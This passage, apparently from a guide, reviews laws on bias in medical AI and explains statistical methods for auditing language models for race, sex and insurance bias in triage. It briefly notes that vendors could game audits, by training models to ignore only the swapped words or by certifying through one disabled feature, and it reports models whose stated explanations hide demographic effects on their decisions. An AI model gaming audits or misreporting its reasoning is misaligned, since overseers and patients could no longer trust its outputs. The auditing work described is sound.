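Several states have passed laws where Congress has not, most often about insurers. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed clinician deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's AI tool must also take the individual patient's circumstances into account and must not discriminate "directly or indirectly" in violation of state or federal law. State regulators may inspect the tool. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related limits in 2025.

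States treat disparate impact differently. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate-impact liability under its civil rights law. An outcome test that finds a large racial gap could therefore support a case in New Jersey but be insufficient on its own in Texas.

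Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful differences in impact. Its list of protected attributes was unusually long and included limited English proficiency, so a request for an interpreter would itself have indicated one. The legislature later postponed the start to June 2026 and continued to debate the content, so a hospital there needs to check the current text. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order specifically criticised Colorado's law.

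Medicare's rules allow private insurers to use algorithms but require them to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. In late 2024, the agency that runs Medicare proposed explicitly requiring these insurers to use AI equitably, but it left that requirement out of the final rule in April 2025.

Medicare's six-state pilot of AI-assisted review shows the value of keeping records. According to Nonalgorithmic, files that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit show that the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. The Section 1557 rule applies to programmes that HHS runs itself, so HHS has good reason to break these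 figures down by race, sex, age and disability.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. A medical model counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, as most software that informs diagnosis or treatment does. The Act also lists emergency patient triage and health insurance pricing as high-risk. The chest-pain model would therefore qualify both as a medical device and as a triage system.

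Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to report performance for specific groups "when appropriate". EU discrimination law covers race, ethnic origin and sex in access to health care, among other grounds, but does not list insurance status.

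European data protection law complicates testing for racial bias because it treats ethnic origin and health as sensitive categories that organisations may process only on limited grounds. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, delete them once they have corrected the bias, and document why they needed them. Sex and insurance status are not sensitive categories, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them, although the patient's health record remains sensitive.

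In practice these conditions favour starting with swap tests, because invented vignettes contain nobody's personal data. Using patients' recorded ethnicity is justified only for questions that vignettes cannot answer, such as whether the model misses more heart attacks among real Black patients. Many European hospitals do not record ethnicity, which an outcome test by race requires. The exception in Article 10(5) is for providers, so a hospital that wants to test a purchased model must find another legal basis.

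The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 to the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and from August 2027 to AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, and extending the exception for sensitive data to hospitals and other users. In December 2025 it also proposed removing medical devices from the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. A hospital needs the consolidated text of the Act to know which duties bind its vendor and when.

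The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 10. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has asked manufacturers to describe in their applications how they will address bias. The stronger obligation comes from the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies, including National Health Service hospitals, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached this duty because it never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, and the court did not accept that as an excuse. A hospital that buys a closed triage model on the vendor's assurance alone would be in a similar position.

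### Should regulators require evidence from inside the model?

These rules call for lists of inputs, examinations of training data, or results by patient group. None of them requires anyone to examine a model's activations or names insurance status as a protected attribute.

| Rule | Who must act | Attributes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | Federally funded providers and insurers, and HHS | Race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability | Inputs used |
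| HTI-1 label, until 28 December 2026 | Developers of certified record software | Race, ethnicity, language, sex, age and others | Inputs used, and the developer's own fairness results |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Makers of AI-enabled devices (recommendation only) | Sex, age, race, ethnicity | Subgroup results |
| California law on insurance review | Health insurers | Those in state and federal discrimination law | Access for inspectors, with no set test |
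| Texas AI law | Developers and users of AI | Those in state and federal discrimination law | Proof of intent |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 13 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Those in EU discrimination law | Examination of data, and subgroup results when appropriate |
| UK Equality Act | Public bodies | Nine characteristics, including race and sex | The body's own checks, in no set form |

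The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence from inside the model. The outside body that assesses a high-risk medical device may demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking compliance. The Act does not specify what the assessors should do with the parameters.

The legal definitions give a good reason to test a model's internals as well as its outputs. Suppose a model never sees the word "Black" but infers from postcode and "no regular doctor" that a patient is probably Black, and lowers the urgency because of that inference. A swap test would miss this. An outcome test would find a gap, but a vendor could attribute it to legitimate medical differences, and American federal agencies no longer pursue gaps alone. Only a test inside the model could show that it was in effect classifying patients by race, which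 is much closer to disparate treatment. Researchers who tested language models on mortgage decisions have likewise called for audits of both outputs and internals.

Internal tests also have two practical advantages. First, a vendor that knows which words a regulator swaps can train its model to ignore only those words, but a regulator with the model's weights can look for the same reliance under other cues. Second, a regulator can run an internal test before the model is used on patients. An outcome test on a live system requires data from enough patients, and some of them may wait too long for a bed before the test can be run.

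The case against a mandate is that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model uses race, as opposed to merely encoding it. A rule against encoding race would fail every model that reads the word "Black". To test for use, researchers switch off internal features, but they still dispute which ones to switch off and what a change in the output then proves. Without a standard, a vendor could pick one feature that seems to represent race, show that switching it off changes nothing, and certify that the model doesn't use race, even though race still affected its answers through other features. Hospitals might trust that certificate more than they should.

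Interpretability tests would also be hard to require because American law places the duty to look for bias mainly on hospitals, which cannot look inside a closed model. Requiring hospitals to run these tests would push them towards open-weight models, whether or not those gave better advice. Vendors could be required to run the tests instead, but this would raise objections about trade secrets, and the tests would have to be repeated with every update.

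For now, the objections are strong enough to rule out a general mandate for internal analysis. Regulators would gain more by requiring swap tests and subgroup results, which are cheaper and which section 92.210 does not require. They could also adopt a version of the EU's access clause, giving an independent auditor the model's weights when real patients' outcomes differ between groups in a way that neither the swap tests nor the patients' medical needs explain. Internal analysis would then be used only when the other tests leave a specific question open, and clinics with no unexplained gap would not have to pay for it.

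A hospital can write such a clause into its purchase contract without waiting for a regulator to adopt one. The contract can also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, and allow the auditor's findings to be published.

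## Running a counterfactual perturbation test

To run a counterfactual perturbation test, an auditor chooses cases, writes versions of each that differ only in the cue, holds everything else fixed, decides which answer to score, runs all the versions and compares the results. A mistake at any of these steps can cause a false alarm or a false pass.

*Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (Mount Sinai, 2025) describes one of the largest tests so far. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for patients described as low-income. Some models also escalated care, especially by recommending mental health evaluations,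 based on the patient's background rather than medical need.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method that used 500 cases. Each case had a control version with no social label and 23 labelled versions. Every model answered four multiple-choice questions about each version: how urgent the case was, which tests to order, where to treat the patient, and whether to assess the patient's mental health. Later studies used the same design for gastroenterology (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*) and dizziness (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*). Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) applied it to GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and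 found no improvement over GPT-4o.

### Choosing the cases

A cue can change a model's answer only if the answer was already a fairly close call. In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to act as an insurer's medical reviewer and choose how surgeons should rebuild a patient's tongue after cancer surgery. The options were a flap of living tissue from the forearm, which usually gives better speech and swallowing, and a cheaper skin graft. The prompt left out the size of the tumour, so either choice was defensible. GPT-4o approved the flap in 30% of runs for a 30-year-old Black man, 60% for a White man of the same age and 73% for an Asian man.

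The researchers then added details of the tumour and a statement that the flap would work better. Approval rose to between 98% and 100% for every combination of race, age, sex and income. An auditor who had tested only the detailed version would have found no racial difference. With the added detail, GPT-4o still approved the flap for only 60% of patients who used illicit drugs.

An audit needs two sets of cases, with separate results for each. The first is a random sample of the hospital's own notes, which shows how often a cue about race, sex or insurance status would change decisions in practice. The second is a set of cases where the decision is close, which clinicians can pick out in advance. This set shows, with fewer cases, whether the model relies on the attribute at all.

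Running one case many times doesn't show how a model handles other cases. All 19,900 of Wu and colleagues' runs concern one type of tongue cancer, so the percentages are fairly precise but may not hold for a broken hip. Results also depend on the kind of note, so a hospital cannot assume that a published rate applies to its own notes. Aljohani and colleagues tested their models on 352 real visits to a children's emergency department and on 245 cases in the style of a triage handbook. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, changed the urgency level it assigned after 58% of demographic additions to the real visits but only 27% of those to the handbook cases.

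A language model that helps write the cases should not be one of the models tested, because its own phrasing might be unusually easy for it to interpret. Omar and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to write their 500 cases, left it out of the comparison, and had two physicians check 200 of the cases. The auditor also needs to remove cases where the swap makes no medical sense, such as a man with an ovarian cyst.

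### Replacing a word or adding a line

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) replaced words in short patient notes. They built the notes from the records of a Boston emergency department and included each patient's age, complaint, vital signs and medications. The records contain no names, so Young and Matthews added first names typical of each patient's sex and race. In one pair, the first note describes Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, and the second describes DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same complaint, vital signs and pain score. After excluding 22 cases tied to one sex, they had 9,346 pairs.

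Replacing a word keeps the note's length and layout the same, so a changed answer has few other explanations. But the note must already contain a word to replace, and triage notes seldom mention insurance. Aljohani and colleagues instead added a line under the note, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured; no coverage for medical services". They wrote 39 of these lines about 18 characteristics, from race to how crowded the department was, and added one at a time.

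Adding a line to a note makes it longer and may also suggest that the added fact matters, since people rarely write down things they consider irrelevant. An auditor can largely avoid this problem by adding the line to every version and changing only its value, for example from "Insurance: commercial" to "Insurance: none", so that the comparison tests a replacement instead of an addition. The design in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) allows this because it includes a positive and a negative version of each of 32 patient characteristics.

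Testing attributes one at a time can miss combined effects, such as a model that penalises lack of insurance only in Black patients. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance together. Each attribute had two values, so every case had 2⁵ = 32 versions. Half described an insured patient and half an uninsured one, with the other four attributes balanced between the halves. Every answer therefore contributes to all five comparisons, and the auditor can also check whether one attribute changes the effect of another.

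Whichever method the auditor chooses, the exact cue matters, because a model may respond to an explicit label and not to a name.

### Holding everything else fixed

The auditor should use the same prompt as the hospital's software, because small changes to the instructions can have large effects. In Young and Matthews's study, GPT-4.1-Nano gave the two members of a pair different urgency levels in 9.9% of pairs with a plain prompt and in 46.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. An instruction to ignore demographics raised the rate for another model, Mistral-Small-3.2, from 12.7% to 34.3%. Aljohani and colleagues' prompt told the models not to use race, language or insurance, so their results may not hold for a hospital whose prompt lacks that instruction.

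The model's version, temperature and hosting company also need to stay the same. Young and Matthews ran their main test of Google's Gemini-3-Flash through one hosting company and their follow-up tests through another, then compared the follow-up answers with those from the main test. In the main test, changing both name and gender altered 11.7% of answers. In the follow-up tests, changing only the gender altered 19.2%, changing only the name altered 18.5%, and removing both altered 18.0%.

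Young and Matthews suggest that the model's answers are more stable when name and gender match. But the three follow-up rates are almost equal even though the changes were quite different, which suggests that the switch of host caused many of the altered answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 ran on a single host throughout, and its follow-up rates of 9.9% to 12.9% were close to the 12.0% in the main test.

Each version also needs a new conversation, because the model's earlier answer about the same case may make its next answer more similar. Wu and colleagues sent every query separately and shuffled the order of the patients. Shuffling helps because the vendor of a commercial API may change the model during a test that lasts several days. If the auditor ran all the White versions on Monday and all the Black versions on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could look like racial bias.

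### Choosing the answer to score

The best output to score is one that staff act on, such as the triage level or the recommended dose. A model that passes on one output can fail on another. In the earlier version of the Mount Sinai study, all nine models' advice on mental health assessment varied significantly with the patient's background, but only two models' judgments of urgency did. The urgency question offered two options, "urgent" and "non-urgent", so it could not detect a change too small to switch the answer. A five-level scale is more sensitive, and the logit difference is more sensitive still where the auditor can obtain it.

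Asking one question per query, as Levartovsky and colleagues did, is best because it prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones. Comparing the model's decisions is a better test than reading its explanations. When the tongue-cancer prompt gave the patient's age, sex and race, GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned race or sex, even though its approval rates for young men ranged from 30% to 73%. When the prompt gave race and social status, GPT-4o called both irrelevant in some explanations, but its approval rates still differed between groups.

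### Why direction matters more than the flip rate

The simplest summary of a swap test is the flip rate, which is the share of cases whose answer changes with the cue. It treats a change for the better and a change for the worse as equal. For triage levels, where a higher number means less urgent, an auditor can compute for each case

Δ = level in version *b* − level in version *a*

A positive Δ means that version *b* got the less urgent level, which Aljohani and colleagues call an undertriage shift. A negative Δ is an overtriage shift. If *U* is the share of cases with an undertriage shift and *O* the share with an overtriage shift, then

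flip rate = *U* + *O*
net shift = *U* − *O*

A model that moves 6% of women down and 6% up has a flip rate of 12% and a net shift of zero. A model that moves 12% down and none up has the same flip rate, but it will make women wait longer.

Young and Matthews report the flip rate and the ratio of *U* to *O*, with the woman's note as version *b*. A ratio above 1 means women got the less urgent level more often than men. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

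| Model | Flip rate | Ratio of *U* to *O* (95% interval) | Net shift against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | 0.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | 4.4% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | −0.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | −1.8% |

Flip rate doesn't show which sex a model disadvantages. NVIDIA's Nemotron has the highest flip rate, and the other four models have similar rates to one another. But Nemotron's changes nearly cancel out, with a slight disadvantage for men, while DeepSeek is the most biased of the five against women. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in roughly 765 pairs and gave it to the man in roughly 355. Among patients with chest pain, the counts were 91 and 10.

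Young and Matthews also removed the name, age and gender from every note, which made the two texts in each pair identical. DeepSeek's flip rate hardly changed, at 11.9%, but its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00. Most of its flips therefore seem to be ordinary run-to-run variation. The flip rate cannot distinguish this variation from an effect of gender, which shows clearly in the direction of the flips.

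A ratio can exaggerate a rare effect, because two flips against one also gives a ratio of 2. The report should therefore give *U* and *O* themselves. Averages of absolute differences, like the flip rate, don't show the direction of the effect. Omar and colleagues' overall bias score in the 2024 version was such an average, so a group that got too many mental health referrals could have the same score as one that got too few.

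An undertriage shift is not necessarily an error. If a model rates a man's sprained ankle as level 3 and a woman's as level 4, level 4 may well be right for both. The test shows that the model treats the two patients differently, but to find out which rating is wrong, the auditor needs clinicians to rate the cases without seeing the cue.

### When "White" also changes the answer

Aljohani and colleagues tested how ten open models assign urgency levels to children, and left one out of the bias results because its answers varied too much between identical runs. Their headline measure, the share of answers that changed after they added a line, was 5.27% for a Qwen2.5-7B model they had trained on triage cases and 16.02% for the same model without that training. The 39 lines in their detailed table average about 6.0% and 19.7%, so the headline figures must come from a different mix of lines or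 cases, but the trained model's answers changed much less often in both sets of figures.

Both figures compare a note that has an added line with the same note without one. This causes trouble when an auditor wants to know about race. The detailed table gives percentages of 352 visits, which convert to whole numbers of children:

| Added line | Trained model: less urgent | Trained model: more urgent | Untrained model: less urgent | Untrained model: more urgent |
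|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12 | 5 | 31 | 25 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 9 | 6 | 37 | 30 |
| Commercial insurance | 27 | 3 | 65 | 5 |
| Uninsured | 14 | 6 | 51 | 18 |

The trained model changed its answer for 17 of 352 children (4.83%) after the line "White" and for 15 (4.26%) after the line "Non-Hispanic Black". The second figure is not by itself evidence that the model discriminates against Black children, because the line "White" changed two more answers.

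The table does not show how many children would get a different level when labeled Black than when labeled White. The number could be as low as 3 if the two labels mostly affected the same children in the same direction, or 32 if they affected entirely different children. The flip rate between the two races is therefore between 0.9% and 9.1%. Finding the exact rate requires comparing the two sets of answers child by child.

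The average difference is easier to recover, because the unlabelled note cancels out:

mean(level as Black − level as White) = mean(level as Black − level unlabelled) − mean(level as White − level unlabelled)

Whenever adding a demographic line changed the trained model's urgency level, the change was exactly one level. "White" moved 12 children down and 5 up, a net change of 7 levels towards less urgent. "Black" moved 9 down and 6 up, a net change of 3. Across all 352 children, the White versions were therefore rated 4 levels less urgent in total than the Black versions, or about 0.01 of a level per child. Flip rates count changes in both directions without cancelling them, so the difference between two flip rates has no clear meaning.

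Adding "White" to a note could change the model's answer for several reasons. Any extra line may tip a close decision. The unlabelled note may not be neutral, because a model can default to a typical patient when race is omitted. Or any unremarkable fact may push the model toward a less urgent level. In the trained model, a line about having an established family doctor moved 27 children to a less urgent level and none to a more urgent one. A line about the department being quiet moved 35 down and 1 up, and "commercial insurance" moved 27 down and 3 up.

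Comparing a labelled note with an unlabelled one is still useful for estimating what would happen if a hospital deleted the race or insurance field before sending notes to the model. The right way to test whether the model treats Black and White patients differently is to compare the Black and White versions of the note.

### Sham lines and positive controls

A sham line, such as "Chart format: electronic", can help to separate these explanations. It has the same format and length as the real cue but carries no information about the patient's health or social position. If two sham lines had each changed the answer for about 16 of the 352 children, the 17 changes after "White" and 15 after "Black" would look like the normal effect of adding any line. If each sham line had changed only two answers, the racial labels would have an effect beyond that of adding an arbitrary line, even if the effect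 was equal for both labels.

Using several sham lines is safer than using one, because a single line might carry an unintended meaning. "Chart format: paper", for example, could suggest a small rural clinic. Aljohani and colleagues had no sham line, which makes some of their results hard to interpret. MedGemma-27B-Text, a medical model from Google, changed its answer after 72% of the demographic lines, and in 55% of cases it moved by more than one level. It always gave the same answer when a prompt was repeated, so chance did not cause these changes. It seems unlikely that the child's race or language itself caused most of them, and a sham line would show whether any added text has the same effect.

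The odds ratios in Levartovsky and colleagues' study have the same limitation. Their models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for patients labeled low-income than for patients with no label, with an odds ratio of 1.49. Part of that increase could come from adding any label at all. Comparing low-income and high-income versions of the same cases would show how much is due to income.

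In a replacement test, the sham is a swap within the same group. Young and Matthews replaced some names with others of the same sex and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". DeepSeek changed its answer in 9.9% of cases, but the changes were almost perfectly balanced, with a ratio of 1.02. Changing only the gender gave a similar flip rate of 11.0% but a ratio of 1.57. The difference between the ratios is good evidence that DeepSeek's bias comes from gender and not from a general sensitivity to wording.

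The audit also needs a positive control, a change that should alter the answer, because a model that ignored every added line would pass a test for insurance bias but be dangerous in a hospital. When Aljohani and colleagues added lines such as "Actively seizing on arrival", their trained model moved every child to a more urgent level, and the untrained model moved 86% of them. The trained model's consistency therefore does not come from ignoring added lines.

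A positive control would also expose a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer. When Young and Matthews asked Gemini-3-Flash to reason step by step, it put 93% of patients at level 1. Its ratio of undertriage to overtriage was a perfect 1.00, but its levels were almost unrelated to the nurses'.

### What the tests have found about insurance

Few audits have varied insurance status directly. The Mount Sinai researchers varied income and housing, which are related to insurance status but not the same as it, and Young and Matthews varied only gender.

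Surprisingly, both the untrained and trained models in Aljohani and colleagues' study rated commercially insured children as slightly less urgent than uninsured children with the same symptoms. The untrained model had almost identical flip rates for the two insurance lines, with 70 changes after "commercial" and 69 after "uninsured", but the net movement towards less urgent levels was 60 children for "commercial" and 33 for "uninsured". For the trained model, the net figures were 24 and 8, a gap of about one level for every 22 children.

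This is the opposite of what most people would fear. One possible explanation is that unremarkable facts have a reassuring effect. If the difference is larger than chance would produce, it is still a fault under a list that permits no effect of insurance on urgency. The prompt told both models to ignore insurance, so a hospital cannot rely on such an instruction to remove the effect.

Liu and colleagues tested three Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's Ernie and Baichuan, on 19 cases with 32 versions of each. They ran every version 25 times per model, which gave 45,600 answers in total. The models recommended sending the patient to another facility 4.5 percentage points more often when the patient had no insurance. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 19 cases, and most of it came from Qwen. Insurance made no significant difference to recommendations for advanced scans.

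Liu and colleagues compared insured patients directly with uninsured ones, so their result does not depend on an unlabelled control. They interpret the extra referrals as a way of refusing treatment, which may reflect Chinese hospitals' reluctance to take patients who cannot pay. The result may therefore not carry over to models trained mainly on English text. A similar pattern would be serious in an American emergency department, because federal law requires hospitals to screen uninsured patients like everyone else.

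Wu and colleagues studied an insurer's decision but did not vary the patient's insurance. Their closest evidence is on income, and it is mixed. GPT-4o approved the better operation in an average of 44% of runs for five rich Californian postcodes and 36% for five poor ones, but the highest rate, 64%, was for a poor district of Los Angeles. The racial pattern also changed when the prompt gave both race and social status, with approval for 57% of high-status Black patients and 24% of high-status White patients. Wu and colleagues write that high-status Asian patients did best, but their table lists only 40% for that group. These reversals suggest that GPT-4o's choices depended heavily on the exact wording of the prompt, so drawing a general conclusion about income from them would be unwise.

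Aljohani et al. and Liu et al. both compared insured patients with uninsured ones. American hospitals see many patients who fall between these groups, including those on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and those under 65 on Medicare. An audit in an American hospital should include at least four values: commercial insurance, Medicare, Medicaid and none. Adding two sham lines makes six versions of each case. Running each version five times for 400 cases would take 12,000 queries, which an auditor can easily send with a script and an API.

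## Telling a demographic effect from the model's own randomness

Running each version of a case several times is worthwhile because sampling can change a model's answer even when the prompt stays the same. If a recommendation changes when "White" replaces "Black", an auditor who ran each version once cannot tell whether the word or chance caused the change.

The noise floor is the share of cases whose answer changes when the auditor reruns the same prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it for a clinical agent, a program that calls a language model repeatedly to take a patient from triage through tests and treatment to the final paperwork. They ran each of 16 vignettes ten times with the same patient description and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Ten runs make 45 pairs for each vignette, so they had 45 × 16 × 6 = 4,320 comparisons. The decisions differed in 374, or 8.7%.

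| Decision | Noise floor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate to intensive care | 2.2% | 0 to 6.7% |
| Give any opioid | 2.5% | 0 to 6.2% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% | 0 to 16.7% |
| Rate as highly urgent (level 1 or 2) | 7.6% | 0 to 17.1% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% | 5.1 to 24.2% |
| Advise caution with controlled substances | 17.9% | 6.4 to 29.6% |

The prompt gave no criteria for the last decision, so some of its variation may come from a vague question. The agent's ten runs all agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision. The noise floor came entirely from the other 21, which were the close calls.

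The floor differed even more between models. Across six of them, it ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini, although these two are about the same size. An auditor therefore cannot use a floor published for another model.

Setting the temperature to zero removes much of this variation, but not always all of it. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with four small models on their own computer, the floor fell to zero for three of them and to 2.7% for Phi-3 Mini. GPT-OSS-20B, which they accessed through an outside company's API, still changed its answer in 2.3% of comparisons. Such companies usually process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests affects how the computer rounds its arithmetic, which can change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

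A test at temperature zero can also mislead if the hospital runs its model at a higher temperature. A word that moves the probability of "Yes" from 49% to 51% changes the answer every time at temperature zero, but makes almost no difference to patients when the software samples its answers. The chest-pain note's shift from 73% to 80% did not change the answer at temperature zero. The auditor should use the hospital's own setting and measure the noise floor at that setting. Taking the majority answer of five runs reduces the noise, by 39% in the main model, but it tests a voting system that the hospital may not use.

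Checking overall averages cannot replace measuring the noise floor. The Mount Sinai researchers re-ran 100 of their vignettes five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions, but answers to individual vignettes could still have changed. A model that recommends a scan for 40 of 100 patients on every run may not pick the same 40 each time.

### How a real effect can hide in the flip rate

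It seems natural to compare the flip rate with the noise floor and report bias only if the flip rate is higher. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this fails. Let *p*ₐ be the probability that the model answers "Yes" to version *a* of a case, and *p*ᵦ the probability for version *b*. Two runs of version *a* differ if the first gives "Yes" and the second "No", or the reverse, so the floors are

*f*ₐ = 2*p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ)
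*f*ᵦ = 2*p*ᵦ(1 − *p*ᵦ)

If the auditor runs each version once, the probability that the answers differ is

flip rate = *p*ₐ(1 − *p*ᵦ) + *p*ᵦ(1 − *p*ₐ) = *p*ₐ + *p*ᵦ − 2*p*ₐ*p*ᵦ

The average of the two floors is *p*ₐ − *p*ₐ² + *p*ᵦ − *p*ᵦ². Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves *p*ₐ² + *p*ᵦ² − 2*p*ₐ*p*ᵦ, which is (*p*ᵦ − *p*ₐ)². Therefore

flip rate = (*f*ₐ + *f*ᵦ)/2 + (*p*ᵦ − *p*ₐ)²

The demographic effect is *p*ᵦ − *p*ₐ, and squaring a small number makes it much smaller.

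| "Yes" to version *a* | "Yes" to version *b* | Floor of *a* | Floor of *b* | Average floor | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

In the second row, ten more patients in every hundred get a "Yes" with the cue, but the flip rate is only 0.01 above the average floor, a difference too small for an audit of ordinary size to detect. In the third row, the effect is the same size, but the flip rate is 0.38, below version *a*'s floor of 0.42. The cue has moved the model closer to certainty, so version *b*'s answers vary less. An auditor who measured the floor only on version *a* would see fewer changes than chance predicts and might pass the model.

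The opposite mistake is to take ordinary variation for bias. In a pilot with four vignettes, Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the patient from a privately insured White man to a Black woman on Medicaid, and 6 of 24 decisions changed. Without a control this would have looked like a finding about race, sex and insurance. But 5 of 24 also changed when they repeated the original description. (They later found that one prompt in the original runs had different wording, which makes the pilot useless as evidence either way.)

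In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews assumed that flip rates below 5% were due to chance instead of measuring a floor for each model, and concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. They measured the floor directly only for Gemini-3-Flash, which changed 2 of 499 answers. The identical pairs with name, age and gender removed give a rough floor for the other models. Mistral-Small-3.2 gave different answers in 13.5% of these pairs and 12.7% of the gender-swapped pairs. For Nemotron-3-Super, the rates were 63.5% and 43.8%. Removing those details may have made these two models less stable, but their flip rates are still weak evidence that either one reacts to gender.

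### Testing direction with paired answers

The direction of the changes shows a demographic effect that the flip rate hides. The probability that only version *b* gets a "Yes" is *p*ᵦ(1 − *p*ₐ), and the probability that only version *a* does is *p*ₐ(1 − *p*ᵦ). The first minus the second is *p*ᵦ − *p*ₐ, so a ten-point effect appears as a ten-point difference.

McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be chance. Suppose an auditor runs 400 notes once as "White" and once as "Black", and the model recommends an immediate bed with probability 0.40 for the White version and 0.30 for the Black one. The expected results are:

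| | Black version: bed | Black version: no bed |
|---|---|---|
| White version: bed | 48 | 112 |
| White version: no bed | 72 | 168 |

The test excludes the 216 notes for which both versions got the same answer. If race made no difference, each of the other 184 would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least as uneven as 112 to 72 would occur only about four times in a thousand. The model very probably treats the two versions differently, although its flip rate of 46% lies between the two noise floors of 42% and 48%.

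This test needs only one run of each version and no estimate of the floor, but it does need enough different cases. Repeat runs of the same few cases do not count towards that number. With 100 notes in the same proportions, the split would be 28 to 18, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated an agent much steadier than this one and raised its probability of answering "Yes" by ten percentage points. McNemar's test detected the effect in 15% of simulated audits with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300.

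Effects in opposite directions can cancel out. When the simulated cue raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected a difference in only 5% of audits, even with 300 cases. If an auditor suspects, for example, that a model undertreats women with chest pain and overtreats women with headaches, they can avoid this problem by testing the two complaints separately. To establish an effect in a single case, the auditor has to run both versions many times.

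For pain scores and other numerical answers, a sign-flip test uses the same logic. The auditor averages the difference between the two versions of each case, then randomly reverses the signs of these averages many thousands of times, recalculating the overall average each time. If few of the recalculated averages are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Correcting for many comparisons

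Most audits test several groups, models and decisions, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. Researchers usually judge a difference by its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the cue has no effect, and often call it significant if the p-value is below 0.05. With 1,386 comparisons and no real effects, about 69 could fall below 0.05 by chance.

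This number came up in Young and Matthews's 2026 audit of pain treatment. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, and analysed 58,080 responses. Each prompt described a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, either stating that identity or implying it with a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment. The researchers compared the responses for each other identity with those for a White man on the same case. All 24 configurations answered six cases that the researchers had drafted with a language model, and 17 of them also answered 50 clinician-written cases from Q-Pain, a public dataset.

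They corrected for multiple comparisons in two ways. They applied the Holm method to each set of seven identities to limit the chance of even one false positive in the set. It multiplies the smallest of the seven p-values by seven, the next by six, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. For example, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of patients with Hispanic women's names 0.12 points higher than that of patients with White men's names. The correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.103, so the difference was no longer statistically significant.

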